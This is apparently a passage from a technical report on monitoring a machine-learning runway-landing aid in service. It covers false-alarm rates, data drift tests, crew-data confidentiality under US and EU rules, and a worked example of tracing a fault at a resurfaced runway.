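With independent frames, an analyst could calculate the necessary threshold. A rate of one flight in 500 corresponds to one frame in 300,000. But consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so false alarms come in runs. Glare that causes one will usually cause dozens. The same rate of 0.1% per frame can therefore produce very different numbers of flagged approaches:

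| How false alarms occur | Ordinary approaches flagged per day |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 90 |
| In runs of 60 frames, or six seconds | 2 |
| On every frame of an affected approach | 0.2 |

The airline cannot calculate which row applies from single frames, so it has to measure the false alarm rate on real flights. For each approach, the software keeps only the highest score that lasted for the minimum time. The analyst might collect these scores from 5,000 ordinary approaches, which takes the fleet 25 days, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest. The expected false alarm rate is then one in 500 approaches, and with 95% probability the true rate is between about one in 1,000 and one in 290. With only 500 approaches and the threshold at the highest score, the 95% range is much wider, from about one in 20,000 to one in 135.

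These ranges assume that the approaches are independent. Data from twenty-five days in June contain no snow and little low sun at the hours when most aircraft land, so a threshold set on those data may produce many false alarms in December. The analyst should check the threshold on flights from other seasons and airports before relying on it.

A longer minimum duration does little to filter out glare that lasts six seconds, and it can hide short faults. Software that requires ten consecutive flagged frames will miss a sideways jump that lasts three. The airline could instead count flagged frames over a longer window. Torens and colleagues designed a pilot display with a counter that covers the last 30 seconds.

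Ordinary flights can show how often a monitor raises false alarms, but they contain too few anomalies to show what fraction it detects. Simulation can supply some of the missing anomalies. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta) presents a framework that generates scenes with changing daylight, rain, snow and fog, both within the operational design domain (ODD) and at its edges, and runs the monitor on them. The resulting detection rate applies only to anomalies that someone thought to simulate, and only if the network responds to simulated conditions, such as snow, much as it would to real ones.

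### Drift across the fleet

Data drift can occur without any single image being unusual, so a monitor that scores images one at a time can miss it. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift after deployment, but does not specify a method.

A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a measure such as image brightness. For every value, the software calculates what share of each sample lies at or below it. The largest difference between the two shares is D. For samples of n and m independent images, the difference is significant at the 5% level if

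D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

With 100,000 images in each sample, the limit is about 0.006. If brightness follows a normal distribution, moving its average by 1.5% of a standard deviation is enough to reach it. The test would correctly detect a change, but such a small change would hardly affect the aid.

A shift in inputs can be statistically significant without being important. In the earlier example, the error rate is 1% on wet runways and 0.1% on dry ones. If the share of approaches to wet runways rises from the assumed 5% to 5.7%, the change is significant in samples of 100,000, but the overall error rate rises only from 0.145% to 0.151%. A rise to 40% is also significant, and it triples the error rate, so the decision to act has to depend on the size of the shift.

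The manufacturer can set the limit by calculating how a shift affects errors. With w as the share of approaches to wet runways, the expected error rate is

0.1% + 0.9% × w.

If the safety assessment allows 0.2%, w may rise to about 11%. The fleet makes about 6,000 approaches a month, enough to estimate a share of that size with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so a month's data would show any breach large enough to matter. The calculation assumes that the error rates for wet and dry runways have not changed, which the airline can check by comparing the aid's estimates with reconstructed trajectories.

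The number of frames can also overstate how much information a sample contains. At 600 frames per approach, 100,000 frames come from only 167 approaches. If the frames from each approach are nearly alike, they hold little more information than 167 images, for which the limit on D is about 0.15. An analyst who enters all the frames into the formula will report drift whenever one week is cloudier than the last. Taking one random frame from each approach avoids most of the problem, but this fleet would need 500 days to collect 100,000 frames that way.

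Testing one measure at a time can miss a change in how often conditions occur together. If 5% of approaches are to wet runways, 10% are in low sun, and the two are unrelated, they coincide on 0.5% of approaches. A new timetable could move every wet-runway approach into low-sun hours, raising that to 5% without changing the share of either condition. The airline should therefore count important combinations directly.

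Fleet averages can also mask a fault in a single camera. In a fleet of 50, even if one aircraft's images become completely different from the others, they can change the fleet's distribution by no more than 0.02, so the software should compare each aircraft with the rest. If an aircraft supplies one image from each of its 120 approaches in a month, the limit on D is about 0.125, which corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. At the 5% level, though, two or three of the 50 aircraft will exceed the limit each month by chance, so an engineer might wait for a second month before inspecting a camera window.

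### Targets, evaluation periods and a year without failures

Under SA-03, the applicant chooses the metrics, targets and evaluation periods. For airworthiness, EASA suggests setting them the way manufacturers already set certification maintenance requirements, the scheduled checks that a safety assessment depends on. *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), a specification from the German standards body DIN, covers the same problem for AI systems in general, but only for performance losses not caused by an attacker.

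For the landing aid, the metric could be the share of approaches on which the error exceeds 10 metres for two seconds, with a target of one in 10,000. At that rate, the fleet should have about 0.6 such approaches a month. If three in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will cause one about every three and a half years. If the true rate triples, the chance of reaching the threshold in a given month is 28%, so the airline would wait nearly four months on average. A threshold of two would shorten the wait but cause a needless investigation about once every eight months. Pooling data from several airlines would allow both a shorter wait and fewer needless investigations, because the expected counts would be larger.

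A year without failures also puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. The 50 aircraft make 73,000 flights a year. By the same calculation as for the 10,000 clean test images, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 3 / 73,000, or about 4 in 100,000 flights. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the airline would need about 300,000 flights without a failure, which would take just over four years.

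The calculation also assumes that the airline would have noticed every failure. If it has usable data from 80% of flights and its checks detect half of the failures on those flights, the 73,000 flights provide as much evidence as 29,200 perfectly monitored ones. The limit then rises to about 1 in 10,000. Like the bound from the approval test, this limit holds only for similar conditions, and it covers only the model version that flew.

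EASA anticipates that applicants will repeat their initial safety analysis with data from service to see whether safety margins have shrunk. For a year with no events, that analysis should use the upper limit on the rate, 4 in 100,000, rather than zero.

### Confident errors on ordinary images

The hardest errors to detect are those where the image looks normal and the aid's confidence is high. For example, suppose almost all the training images showed runways 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. On a 3-degree path, a runway 30 metres wide and 2,000 metres long seen from 2,000 metres away has exactly the same outline in the image as one of the larger runways seen from 3,000 metres away. The aid may well report the smaller runway's distance as 3,000 metres, which is 1,000 metres too far.

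The smaller runway is paved and has standard markings, so it is within the ODD. Brightness, contrast and edge content are normal. The aid's standard error is small because the outline is sharp. A RAIM-style check that assumed the larger dimensions would also pass, since all four corners fit the wrong position perfectly. The number of painted stripes at the threshold differs between the two runways, but the network may not use this difference.

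*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for images that look valid and produce confident outputs. It checks whether the network's internal features include those that the last stage has been shown to rely on when it calculates the position. If they are absent, the image is "out-of-model-scope", and the system should discard the estimate. This could catch a confident estimate that the network derived from a line of trees with no runway in view. On the narrow runway, however, the edges and threshold are present, so the monitor could find all the features it checks for.

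Comparing the landing aid's output with an independent position reveals the kilometre error immediately, because the comparison does not depend on how the image looks or on the aid's confidence level. The disagreement event and the reconstructed trajectory are therefore the most valuable of the five for the landing aid, and a manufacturer with limited recording space should give priority to the data required for these two.

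*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* points out that vision-based landing needs no ground equipment at the airport and does not rely directly on satellite navigation. Airlines would value it most where satellite signals are jammed and the runway has no instrument landing system, but there the on-board comparison has no second position to use. After the flight, analysts could still reconstruct the approach from the inertial sensors, working backwards from touchdown. An inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour accumulates an error of about 31 metres in a minute. When the aircraft stops, its true speed is zero, so any speed the inertial system still shows is an error, which software can use to remove much of the drift.

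Designers may also combine the camera's estimate with measurements from other sensors in a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging measurements according to their uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes this use. If satellite navigation is one of those sensors, the combined position depends partly on the satellite position, so comparing the two is not an independent check. The aircraft therefore has to record the camera's estimate before the filter changes it.

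Finally, both sources may be wrong at once. When a designer relies on two independent items, EASA wants evidence that their errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the aid and the reference each have a serious error on one approach in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one approach in a million. If a tenth of the aid's errors coincide with errors in the reference, perhaps because both use the same faulty runway survey, both will be wrong on one in 10,000. In a year of 73,000 flights, the airline should expect 0.07 double errors in the first case and about seven in the second. A year of data could therefore distinguish the two cases, but only if analysts can identify the double errors. Two positions that are wrong in the same way agree and produce no disagreement event, so analysts need a trajectory based on a third source, such as the touchdown point and a fresh survey of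 the runway.

The landing aid's errors are easier to detect because an aircraft's position can be measured in several ways. For the DLR drone, no second instrument recorded whether a person was standing on the landing site. The network missed about one mannequin in eight even inside the ODD, and the researchers know this only because they labelled images by hand. Labelling works well for errors that common, but if the network missed a person in only one image in 1,000, a random sample of 587 images would contain no misses more than half the time.

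## Non-punitive use of the data and whom it protects

When a landing aid reports a wrong position, an analyst needs to know whether the pilot noticed the error and whether they followed the aid or switched it off. The analyst learns this from a recording of the pilot's work. Airline pilots accept such recordings largely because their airlines have promised, usually in a signed agreement, to use them for safety and not for discipline.

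Annex 6 to the ICAO convention requires flight data programs to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data, according to *飛行データ解析プログラム実施に関する指針* (2008), a guideline for airlines from Japan's civil aviation bureau. The bureau adds that the state should respect this aim as well as the airlines.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, lists penalties from employers or regulators, public disclosure, criminal charges and civil suits as misuses of safety information. An airline can promise that it and its managers won't misuse the data, but only the law can restrain regulators, prosecutors and courts.

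### The agreement and the gatekeeper

In Europe, airline management and pilots' representatives agree on a procedure for protecting crew identity. It sets out who may see data that identifies the crew, how the airline asks a crew about an event, how long it keeps the data, when it may call for extra training and when it may disclose a name. During the consultation on the 2025 changes, a commenter suggested letting management adopt the procedure alone if the two sides could not agree. EASA kept the requirement for agreement, noting that it had applied for more than ten years with very few reported difficulties.

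The flight data do not include the pilots' names, but anyone who knows the date and flight number can find the names in the airline's roster. An airline can therefore hide the date and flight number from its analysts and let only the gatekeeper, often a pilot representative, match an event with the roster.

Removing the date and flight number from a safety notice may not be enough to hide who was flying. Suppose a notice describes a long landing at a small island airport in March, at night and in a strong crosswind. If the airline landed there 60 times that month, a quarter of the landings were at night, and a fifth of those were in strong crosswinds, the description fits three flights. Colleagues could probably guess the crew. A vaguer notice would protect the crew better, but other pilots would learn less from it.

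One commenter told EASA that in a small company, everybody in operations inevitably has access to identified data. EASA replied that even there, only specifically authorised post holders should have it.

The gatekeeper needs the crew's names only until the conversation with them is over, but analysts need the flight data for years. Even after the gatekeeper's notes are deleted, anyone with the original recording and an old roster can still identify the crew, so the airline has to restrict access to both for as long as it keeps them.

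Every agreement also needs exceptions, and an airline will usually reserve the right to disclose a name in cases of crime, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Accident investigators have their own legal powers to obtain recordings, which a contract between an airline and its pilots cannot limit. Disclosing a name is different from punishing somebody, since the training department may need the name to arrange a simulator session. EASA clarified this point in its text in 2025. The procedure used to define when "protection of the information source may be withdrawn", and now defines when "flight crew identity may be disclosed".

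### From a detected event to a phone call

In the earlier example, an aircraft is flying at 165 knots at 400 feet on approach. The software finds the event the morning after the flight, and an analyst validates it and classes it as significant. The screen shows the aircraft type, the airport and the traces, but not the date or flight number. The analyst cannot tell from the traces why the aircraft was so high to begin with, so he or she sends the event's reference number to the gatekeeper.

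The gatekeeper finds the crew in the roster, phones the captain, and explains that the call is confidential. The captain recalls that air traffic control kept the aircraft at 5,000 feet until nine miles from the runway. At 1,000 feet the first officer suggested abandoning the approach, but the captain expected the speed to settle within seconds. The gatekeeper passes this account to the analyst without the crew's names.

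The analyst can now search the stored data for other aircraft that were still at 5,000 feet nine miles out. If there are 20 such approaches, the airline has good reason to discuss the arrival with air traffic control. The captain's decision to continue the approach matters too. The gatekeeper might offer the captain a replay or, if the agreement provides for it, recommend a simulator session.

If the captain says during the conversation that the crew routinely ignores the limits to save time, the gatekeeper has to consider whether an exception applies. The agreement should give that decision to a small panel that includes a pilot representative, because a gatekeeper deciding alone could come under pressure from management or colleagues.

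### American and European law

The US rule is section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA adopted with *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Except for criminal or deliberate acts, the FAA will not use data from an approved FOQA program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees. An airline may run a program without approval, but the airline then lacks this protection, according to the FAA's advisory circular *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). The FAA can withdraw approval if the airline fails to make a correction that its own data show is necessary.

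An airline with an approved program also gives the FAA data aggregated across many flights. In its proposal for the rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), the FAA said that it might use these data to develop new safety rules or remedy problems. An airline could therefore avoid a fine for what its data revealed and still have to change its procedures.

Separate rules govern public disclosure. *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) updated the FAA's order protecting information it receives from approved voluntary programs. Part 193, the regulation behind the order, still lets the FAA disclose protected information to correct a continuing unsafe condition or to support a criminal investigation. Congress has also limited what the FAA may release, through a statute (reproduced by CustomsMobile) that covers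 FOQA data and information submitted in connection with a safety management system (SMS), including one required by regulation.

These American rules restrict the FAA but do not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot, which is why the agreement with the pilots matters. A court could still order the airline to hand over data in a civil suit, a risk that AVweb's *FOQA* also points out.

EU law applies directly to the employer. The air operations rules require an airline's FDM program to be non-punitive and to contain safeguards for the sources of the data. Under Regulation 376/2014, on occurrence reporting, employers may not penalise staff for the contents of a report that they made or that mentions them. States may not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements that they learn of only through such a report, although national criminal law still applies.

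Article 16(10) of the regulation removes these protections in cases of wilful misconduct. It also removes them when someone shows a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or a serious loss of safety. An ordinary misjudgement of approach speed falls far short of this threshold.

An FDM exceedance is not an occurrence report, so a pilot who reports a bad landing could in principle be better protected than one whose bad landing is only captured by a recorder. EASA's 2025 decision aligns the conditions for protecting crew identity in FDM with the regulation's principles for protecting reporters. It also requires the airline's internal compliance checks to cover the identity procedure. Finally, it clarifies what FDM information may go to the person in charge of an alternative training program,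 which an airline designs around its own operations.

EASA also recommends protecting crew identity consistently when an airline uses flight data for purposes other than safety, such as measuring fuel use. This is guidance, and EASA notes that an authority cannot raise a finding against an airline merely for not following guidance, so pilots who want firm limits on such uses have to negotiate them.

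Neither system exempts anyone from reporting. In the EU, a pilot who has to report an occurrence must normally do so within 72 hours, even if the FDM software would also detect it. An airline that finds a reportable occurrence in its FDM data must report it too.

### When crews do not trust the program

A recorder works whether or not pilots trust their airline, but without that trust the airline loses their explanations and their reports of problems that the recorder misses. In a survey of 270 pilots based in Australia, *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* found that 54% lacked confidence in their organisation's just culture, the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for serious misconduct. The main reason pilots gave for withholding information was fear of reprisal from their employer.

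*The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compared Australian results with answers from 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law defines just culture. Of the European pilots, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, compared with 57% of the Australians. A third (33%) of the Europeans had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it, compared with 53% of the Australians. These differences are consistent with a benefit from legal protection, but Australian and European airlines differ in other ways too. The Australian figures of 57% who trust their airline's just culture and 54% who lack confidence in its policy also add up to more than 100%, so the two studies probably counted the answers differently.

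Evidence from China bears more directly on flight data. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) required airlines to fit quick access recorders (QARs) in 1997 but left them to decide how to use the data. *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that managers then fined and suspended pilots for exceedances and named them in notices to the whole fleet. Pilots could be punished for a landing at 1.6 g (1.6 times the acceleration of gravity).

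At Shanghai Airlines, crews responded by saying as little as possible, and the information analysts did get was often two or three weeks old. Captains also began making more of the landings themselves, because the airline punished them for their first officers' mistakes. First officers therefore got less practice at landing, which the airline was trying to improve.

The airline tried a new policy in 2005 and fully adopted it in 2006. Under the policy, it would not discipline or name crews who reported a minor or moderate exceedance within 48 hours, if the data confirmed their report and they had had no related exceedance in the previous 12 months. For a severe exceedance, the airline still named the crew and could still fine them, suspend them for 30 days and require retraining.

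| Year | Policy | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Punitive | 4 |
| 2005 | Trial of the new policy | 262 |
| 2006 | New policy | 540 |
| 2007 | New policy | 716 |

The manager who designed the policy told Rosenkrans that the exceedance rate had not risen and that captains were comfortable letting first officers fly again. The reports are weaker evidence of trust than the table makes them appear, because pilots now needed to report to avoid discipline, and many reports concerned landings they only suspected had been too hard or too long. Still, the airline heard about events within two days instead of two or three weeks.

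Managers were harder to persuade. One asked which fleet a de-identified event came from, because he intended to act only if it was his. When he learned that it was, he asked whether the captain or the first officer was to blame. In 2009, a CAAC official acknowledged that some airlines still used flight data mainly to punish pilots.

In *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), CAAC presented scored assessments of pilots' behaviour and lists of misconduct as ways to build a "positive and just safety culture". It reported that events caused by human factors in north-east China fell by 59% from the third quarter of 2020 to the fourth. The paper does not mention QAR data, so it is not evidence that airlines still penalise exceedances. If staff know that events will lower their scores, they may report fewer of them, which could also explain a fall in recorded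 events.

### What the Mangalore inquiry found

On 22 May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737-800 overran the runway at Mangalore and fell into a gorge, killing 158 of the 166 people on board. Gokhale (2010), in *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV*, examined and rejected the explanation that fear of being called in over a hard landing caused the accident, although the airline had a reputation among its pilots for making such calls.

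The airline counselled pilots for landings above 1.65 g, although the manufacturer's maintenance manual gave a limit of 2.1 g, to be considered along with other parameters. The airline said that an official of the Indian regulator had given a third figure, 1.8 g, in a verbal instruction. Pilots told the court of inquiry that being called to the flight safety department could damage their careers, and several said that trying to land within the limits was stressful.

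Two months before the accident, the department counselled the captain about a 1.9 g landing the previous December. Colleagues said he was upset because it was his first such incident and the first officer had been flying. The head of flight safety described the meeting as friendly, and no pilot gave the court a specific example of harsh counselling.

On the day of the accident, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway at about 200 feet and 164 knots, instead of the normal 50 feet and 144 knots. It touched down 5,200 feet along an 8,033-foot runway, after the first officer had called three times for a go-around. The court concluded that the counselling was not a contributing factor. It reasoned that FDM would have exposed this approach even if the aircraft had stopped in time, so a soft touchdown could not have saved the captain from another reprimand. It blamed his failure to abandon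 the approach and thought that grogginess after a long sleep during the cruise might have impaired his judgement.

The court nevertheless recommended that counselling be non-punitive unless punishment was absolutely necessary, and that it address serious violations or repeated errors. The confusion over limits seems to have continued after the recommendation. According to inquiry findings copied in a forum thread, *Air India Runway Excursion*, the regulator had still not comprehensively revised its exceedance limits when the airline had a later overrun.

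### Crews who supervise a learned function

Data recorded to monitor a neural network also describes the pilots who use it, and it could affect their careers. Suppose the landing aid shows the aircraft on the centreline when it is 15 metres to the right. One pilot corrects after two seconds and another after eight. If the fleet average is eight seconds and the safety assessment assumed three, the problem lies in the assessment or the display, and a manager who blamed individual pilots for inattention would hide it.

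Blame would also distort the error rate. In the earlier example, error rates of 1% on wet runways and 0.1% on dry ones gave 0.145% overall, with one approach in twenty to a wet runway. Suppose crews learn that a slow response to an error leads to a meeting with the chief pilot, and they stop using the aid on four out of five wet-runway approaches. The recorded rate falls to

(0.95 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%) / 0.96 = 0.109%.

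The aid appears a quarter better, although it has not changed. An airline that penalised pilots for switching the aid off could cause the opposite problem, because crews might leave it on when they had good reason to distrust it.

Existing FDM agreements are between an airline and its pilots, so they do not bind the manufacturer. Before sharing any data with the manufacturer, the airline should therefore require it by contract to observe the same limits on use, access and retention. Pilots' representatives need time to consider such a change. EASA delayed its 2025 conditions by two years partly because some of them may require airlines to amend their agreements with crews, so a manufacturer should raise the change long before the first machine learning aid enters service.

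The airline can also share only part of the record with the manufacturer. To find out why the aid was wrong, the manufacturer needs the images, the estimates, the independent position and the software version. It rarely needs to know exactly when a pilot disconnected the aid. The airline could keep the detailed crew response and pass on a broad category, such as "corrected within five seconds", and the gatekeeper could obtain more detail when the manufacturer needs it. Removing the flight number would give little extra protection, because a time-stamped image of a runway is often enough to find the flight on a public tracking site. The airline must instead keep the roster from outsiders, because it links the flight to its crew.

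### Whether to protect the companies too

The aid's record can also harm the airline and the manufacturer. Regulators might fine them, passengers might sue them, and competitors might use these companies' error rates in advertisements. Companies that fear this have a reason to record less or to look less closely at what they record.

The US rule already addresses this concern for airlines, since it protects the operator as well as its employees. In its 2000 proposal, the FAA said it wanted to encourage voluntary programs. EASA made a similar argument when it declined to apply its new FDM conditions to operators with voluntary programs, reasoning that stricter conditions might dissuade some operators from starting one and so reduce safety. The definition in LegalFix's *§ 13.401* covers digital flight data gathered during aircraft operations, which could well include the landing aid's recorded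 estimates if the airline makes them part of an approved program. But the rule does not protect the aid's manufacturer, which is neither the operator nor one of its employees.

Publicity can also penalise the more careful company. Suppose two manufacturers' aids each make 20 serious errors in 100,000 approaches. The first manufacturer's monitoring finds ten of its aid's errors, and the second's finds two. If a newspaper publishes the counts, the first manufacturer's aid looks five times as bad as the second's. This gives the first manufacturer a reason to search less.

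The argument against protecting the data is that other people need to know what it contains. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018, American pilots' unions complained that Boeing had not told them about the flight control software involved. Pilots can reasonably want both confidentiality for crews and openness about equipment. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers of large airliners to submit safety-critical information to the FAA and set penalties for knowingly withholding it.

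The analogy between crews and companies breaks down because an airline can usually learn from a fast approach without knowing who flew it, but cannot protect its passengers from a faulty landing aid without knowing which product and software version are faulty. A company can also insure itself against claims, whereas a single published mistake can end a pilot's career. Protecting companies from civil suits would leave injured passengers to bear the cost, and the bargain with crews does not justify that.

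Protection from fines is easier to defend. A regulator could agree not to penalise a manufacturer for an error found through the manufacturer's own monitoring, as long as the manufacturer promptly reported the error, warned every airline using the aid and corrected the fault. The regulator would withdraw this protection if the manufacturer concealed an error or failed to act on it, much as the FAA can withdraw approval of a FOQA program. The regulator could also publish confirmed faults, the versions affected and the remedies. It could give any error count together with the number of flights examined and the share of errors that the monitoring is likely to detect, so that more careful companies don't look worse for finding more errors.

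## From a detected anomaly to a corrective action

If flight data show that crews often arrive too high at one airport, the airline can change their training or ask air traffic control for an earlier descent. If the data show that a landing aid gives wrong positions there, the airline can tell its pilots to switch it off, but only the manufacturer can repair it. European rules provide a separate route for each kind of problem. A fault in a learned function usually needs both routes, and cases do not pass easily between them when the only evidence of the fault is statistical.

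### The airline's route

In the earlier example, air traffic control kept an aircraft at 5,000 feet until nine miles from the runway, and the approach became unstable. Suppose the analyst finds eight unstable approaches from this arrival in a month, compared with a monthly average of five over the past year. The analyst validates the events and passes the trend to the safety manager, who enters it in the safety management system (SMS) as a hazard.

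The safety manager then assesses the risk, asking how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it could be. A briefing for crews usually needs no further approval, but a costly change or a formal request to air traffic control may go to the safety review board, a committee of senior managers.

In its 2025 decision, EASA added the flight data monitoring (FDM) program to the sources airlines should use to manage risk, and made it part of the responsibilities of the safety manager and the safety review board. It also set conditions for telling flight crews about the program's results. After these changes, an airline will find it harder to justify producing monthly FDM charts without acting on them.

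Suppose air traffic control agrees to clear aircraft to descend earlier. If there are five unstable approaches the next month, the change may have achieved nothing, because the airline acted after an unusually bad month and the count would probably have returned to its average anyway. The airline should therefore compare later months with the whole previous year. If the true average is five a month, a month with two or fewer occurs by chance about one time in eight, but three months with a total of six or fewer occur less than one time in a hundred, so the safety manager needs about three months of data before closing the case.

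### The manufacturer's route

Part 21 is the EU regulation on the certification of aircraft and their parts. It continues to bind the design approval holder after the aircraft enters service. EASA lists the main steps as follows:

| Step | Point in Part 21 | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, investigate and analyse data | 21.A.3A(a) | Design approval holder |
| Report potential unsafe conditions | 21.A.3A(b) | Design approval holder |
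| Investigate them | 21.A.3A(c) | Design approval holder |
| Determine that a condition is unsafe | 21.A.3B(b) | EASA |
| Determine the required action | 21.A.3B(d)3 | EASA, normally on the holder's proposal |
| Set the time allowed for it | 21.A.3B(d)4 | EASA |
| Issue an airworthiness directive | 21.A.3B(b) | EASA |

An airworthiness directive is binding. After the deadline, an airline may not fly an affected aircraft until it has carried out the required action. For less serious faults, the manufacturer can publish a service bulletin, which recommends a repair that airlines are usually free to decline.

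EASA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others. A software fault is easily shown to exist in others, because every aircraft with the same version has it. But many faults in learned functions may never count as unsafe conditions, because EASA will initially accept only those functions whose errors could not be catastrophic or hazardous. Repairing such faults would then depend on a voluntary bulletin and on how seriously each airline treats the problem in its SMS.

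### Why a learned function's fault can fall between them

Suppose a pilot reports that the landing aid showed the aircraft too far to the left. A mechanic finds a clean camera and a computer that passes its self-test. To be safe, the mechanic replaces the computer, but the new one contains the same frozen model and makes the same error. The mechanic writes in the maintenance record that no fault was found. The airline's FDM analyst sees that the crew flew well and closes the case, and no one reports the error to the manufacturer.

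European rules on continuing airworthiness connect the two routes. When an airline's airworthiness managers find a condition that could endanger an aircraft, they must report it to both the authority and the company responsible for the design. This works well for a cracked bracket, which is clearly a defect as soon as someone sees it. A wrong estimate from the landing aid may not be a defect, because EASA approved the aid knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. If the safety assessment assumed one large error in 10,000 approaches, the evidence of a fault would be a higher error rate, which can only be measured over many approaches.

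EASA's 2025 decision narrows this gap. The minimum set of risks that an FDM program should monitor now includes "indications that the airworthiness of the aircraft may be affected". Some airlines already used flight data to look for failing equipment, but under the new conditions, every required program is expected to do so. Repeated disagreement between the landing aid and an independent position is an obvious candidate. EASA names design organisations among those affected, but the changes it lists do not require airlines to send them flight data. An airline could therefore detect the disagreement, validate it and handle it entirely within its own SMS.

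A manufacturer can deal with this in the sales contract, for example by requiring the airline to send the numerical record of every validated disagreement within a week, along with the images while the aircraft still has them.

### Scheduled checks on design assumptions

EASA's concept paper offers a stronger connection, but only in one sentence. It suggests that applicants for airworthiness approval could meet objective SA-03, on metrics and thresholds for service, through "a CCMR approach" (candidate certification maintenance requirement).

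Certification maintenance requirements, the scheduled tasks on which an aircraft's safety assessment depends, mostly look for failures that nobody would notice in normal flying. For example, suppose a backup power supply fails once in 100,000 flight hours on average, and the crew has no indication of the failure. If mechanics test the supply every 1,000 hours, the probability that it is dead at a random moment is about

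1,000 / (2 × 100,000) = 0.5%.

If they test it every 10,000 hours, the probability is about 5%. The manufacturer calculates the longest acceptable interval between tests from the probability that its safety assessment allows. The task remains a candidate until a committee with members from the manufacturer, airlines and the authority reviews it. The task becomes a mandatory limitation if the ordinary maintenance program does not cover it adequately.

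A design assumption about the landing aid can become false without anyone noticing, just as the backup supply can fail unnoticed. The safety assessment might assume that one approach in twenty is to a wet runway and that large errors occur on one approach in 10,000. The scheduled task would be to compare both figures with data from service, at an interval that depends on how much harm could build up between checks. If the rate of large errors tripled, a fleet making 6,000 approaches a month would have 1.2 extra large errors between monthly checks and about 14 between yearly ones.

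If the check became a mandatory limitation, an airline that skipped it would be operating an aircraft overdue for required maintenance, which is a much stronger incentive than a request from the manufacturer. A mechanic can test a power supply on one aircraft in an afternoon, but an airline with two aircraft making 240 approaches a month would expect only one large error in about three and a half years. The mandatory task for a small airline would therefore have to be sending its data to the manufacturer, which would do the calculation for all operators.

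EASA also wants the data gathered under SA-03 to let analysts determine possible root causes and trigger corrective action. A monthly count could be enough to trigger corrective action, but the manufacturer also needs some of the recorded inputs to determine possible root causes.

### Errors at a resurfaced runway

A runway 45 metres wide has an old strip of pale concrete, 24 metres wide, along its right edge. In April the airport covers both in the same black asphalt and repaints the white lines along the runway's edges. In May an airline's 50 aircraft make 6,000 approaches, including 40 to this runway, 12 of them in wet conditions. On nine of those 12, the landing aid reports the aircraft about 12 metres left of its true position. The 5,960 approaches to other runways produce one large error.

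**Triage.** The FDM analyst decides whether the finding is real. At the assumed rate, 40 approaches should produce 0.004 large errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for nine. The nine events come from eight aircraft, which rules out a single dirty camera. A runway survey error would shift all 40 approaches by the same amount, but on the other 31 the aid agrees with the independent position to within a few metres. The airport's instrument landing system also agrees with the independent position. The analyst validates the events and sends them to the safety manager and the airline's airworthiness managers.

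**Interim limits.** A pilot who followed the display exactly would land 12 metres right of the centreline. The main wheels of a typical narrow-body jet are about four metres from the aircraft's centreline, so the right wheels would be less than seven metres from the runway edge. The head of flight operations, advised by the safety manager, tells crews not to use the aid on this runway. Nine validated events are enough for this decision because, if it is wrong, the only consequence is that pilots fly 40 approaches a month without an optional aid.

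The airline reports the fault to the authority and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must decide whether to warn other operators. If those operators make 400 approaches a month to this runway in similar weather, each week of delay means about 20 more large errors. The manufacturer should therefore send the warning as soon as its engineers reproduce the error from a few images, without waiting to learn the cause. If EASA decides that the condition is unsafe, it can make the limit binding through a directive.

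Shutting the aid down completely on this runway would also stop the collection of evidence. Where the installation allows, the airline should keep the aid running and recording with its display off.

**Root-cause analysis.** The manufacturer's engineers run the approved model on the saved images and obtain the same 12-metre error. The error disappears when they edit the images to make the strip pale again, and also when they leave the strip black but brighten the painted edge line. The network evidently finds the runway edge mainly from the change in surface colour. In the wet, the paint is dull, and the network mistakes the far side of the strip for the edge. It therefore places the centreline too far right by half the width of the strip, or 12 metres.

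The fault comes from the training data. In nearly all the images, the ground outside the edge line was a different colour from the runway, so the network could do well without using the line. The resurfaced runway is paved and has standard markings, which puts it inside the operational design domain (ODD). The fault therefore concerns every runway with pavement of the same colour beyond its edge lines. Engineers find 60 such runways in aerial photographs and extend the interim limit to all of them. EASA asks applicants to do similar work before approval, by studying where in the ODD the model's errors are largest and responding with limits, changes to the system's architecture or other measures.

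**Choosing a repair.** The manufacturer decides to add a check in conventional software and to retrain the network. The check would compare the width of the runway in the image with the width in a database. In this case it would find 69 metres instead of 45 and reject the estimate. The check is easy to test and, even without retraining, would make the system give no estimate instead of a confident but wrong one. The manufacturer also retrains the network because the check alone would leave the aid unavailable on these runways in much wet weather.

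To retrain the model, the engineers add images of runways with matching pavement and keep some entire runways out of training for the final test. If they divided the images at random, nearly identical pictures of the same runway would end up in both the training and test sets, and the test would be too easy.

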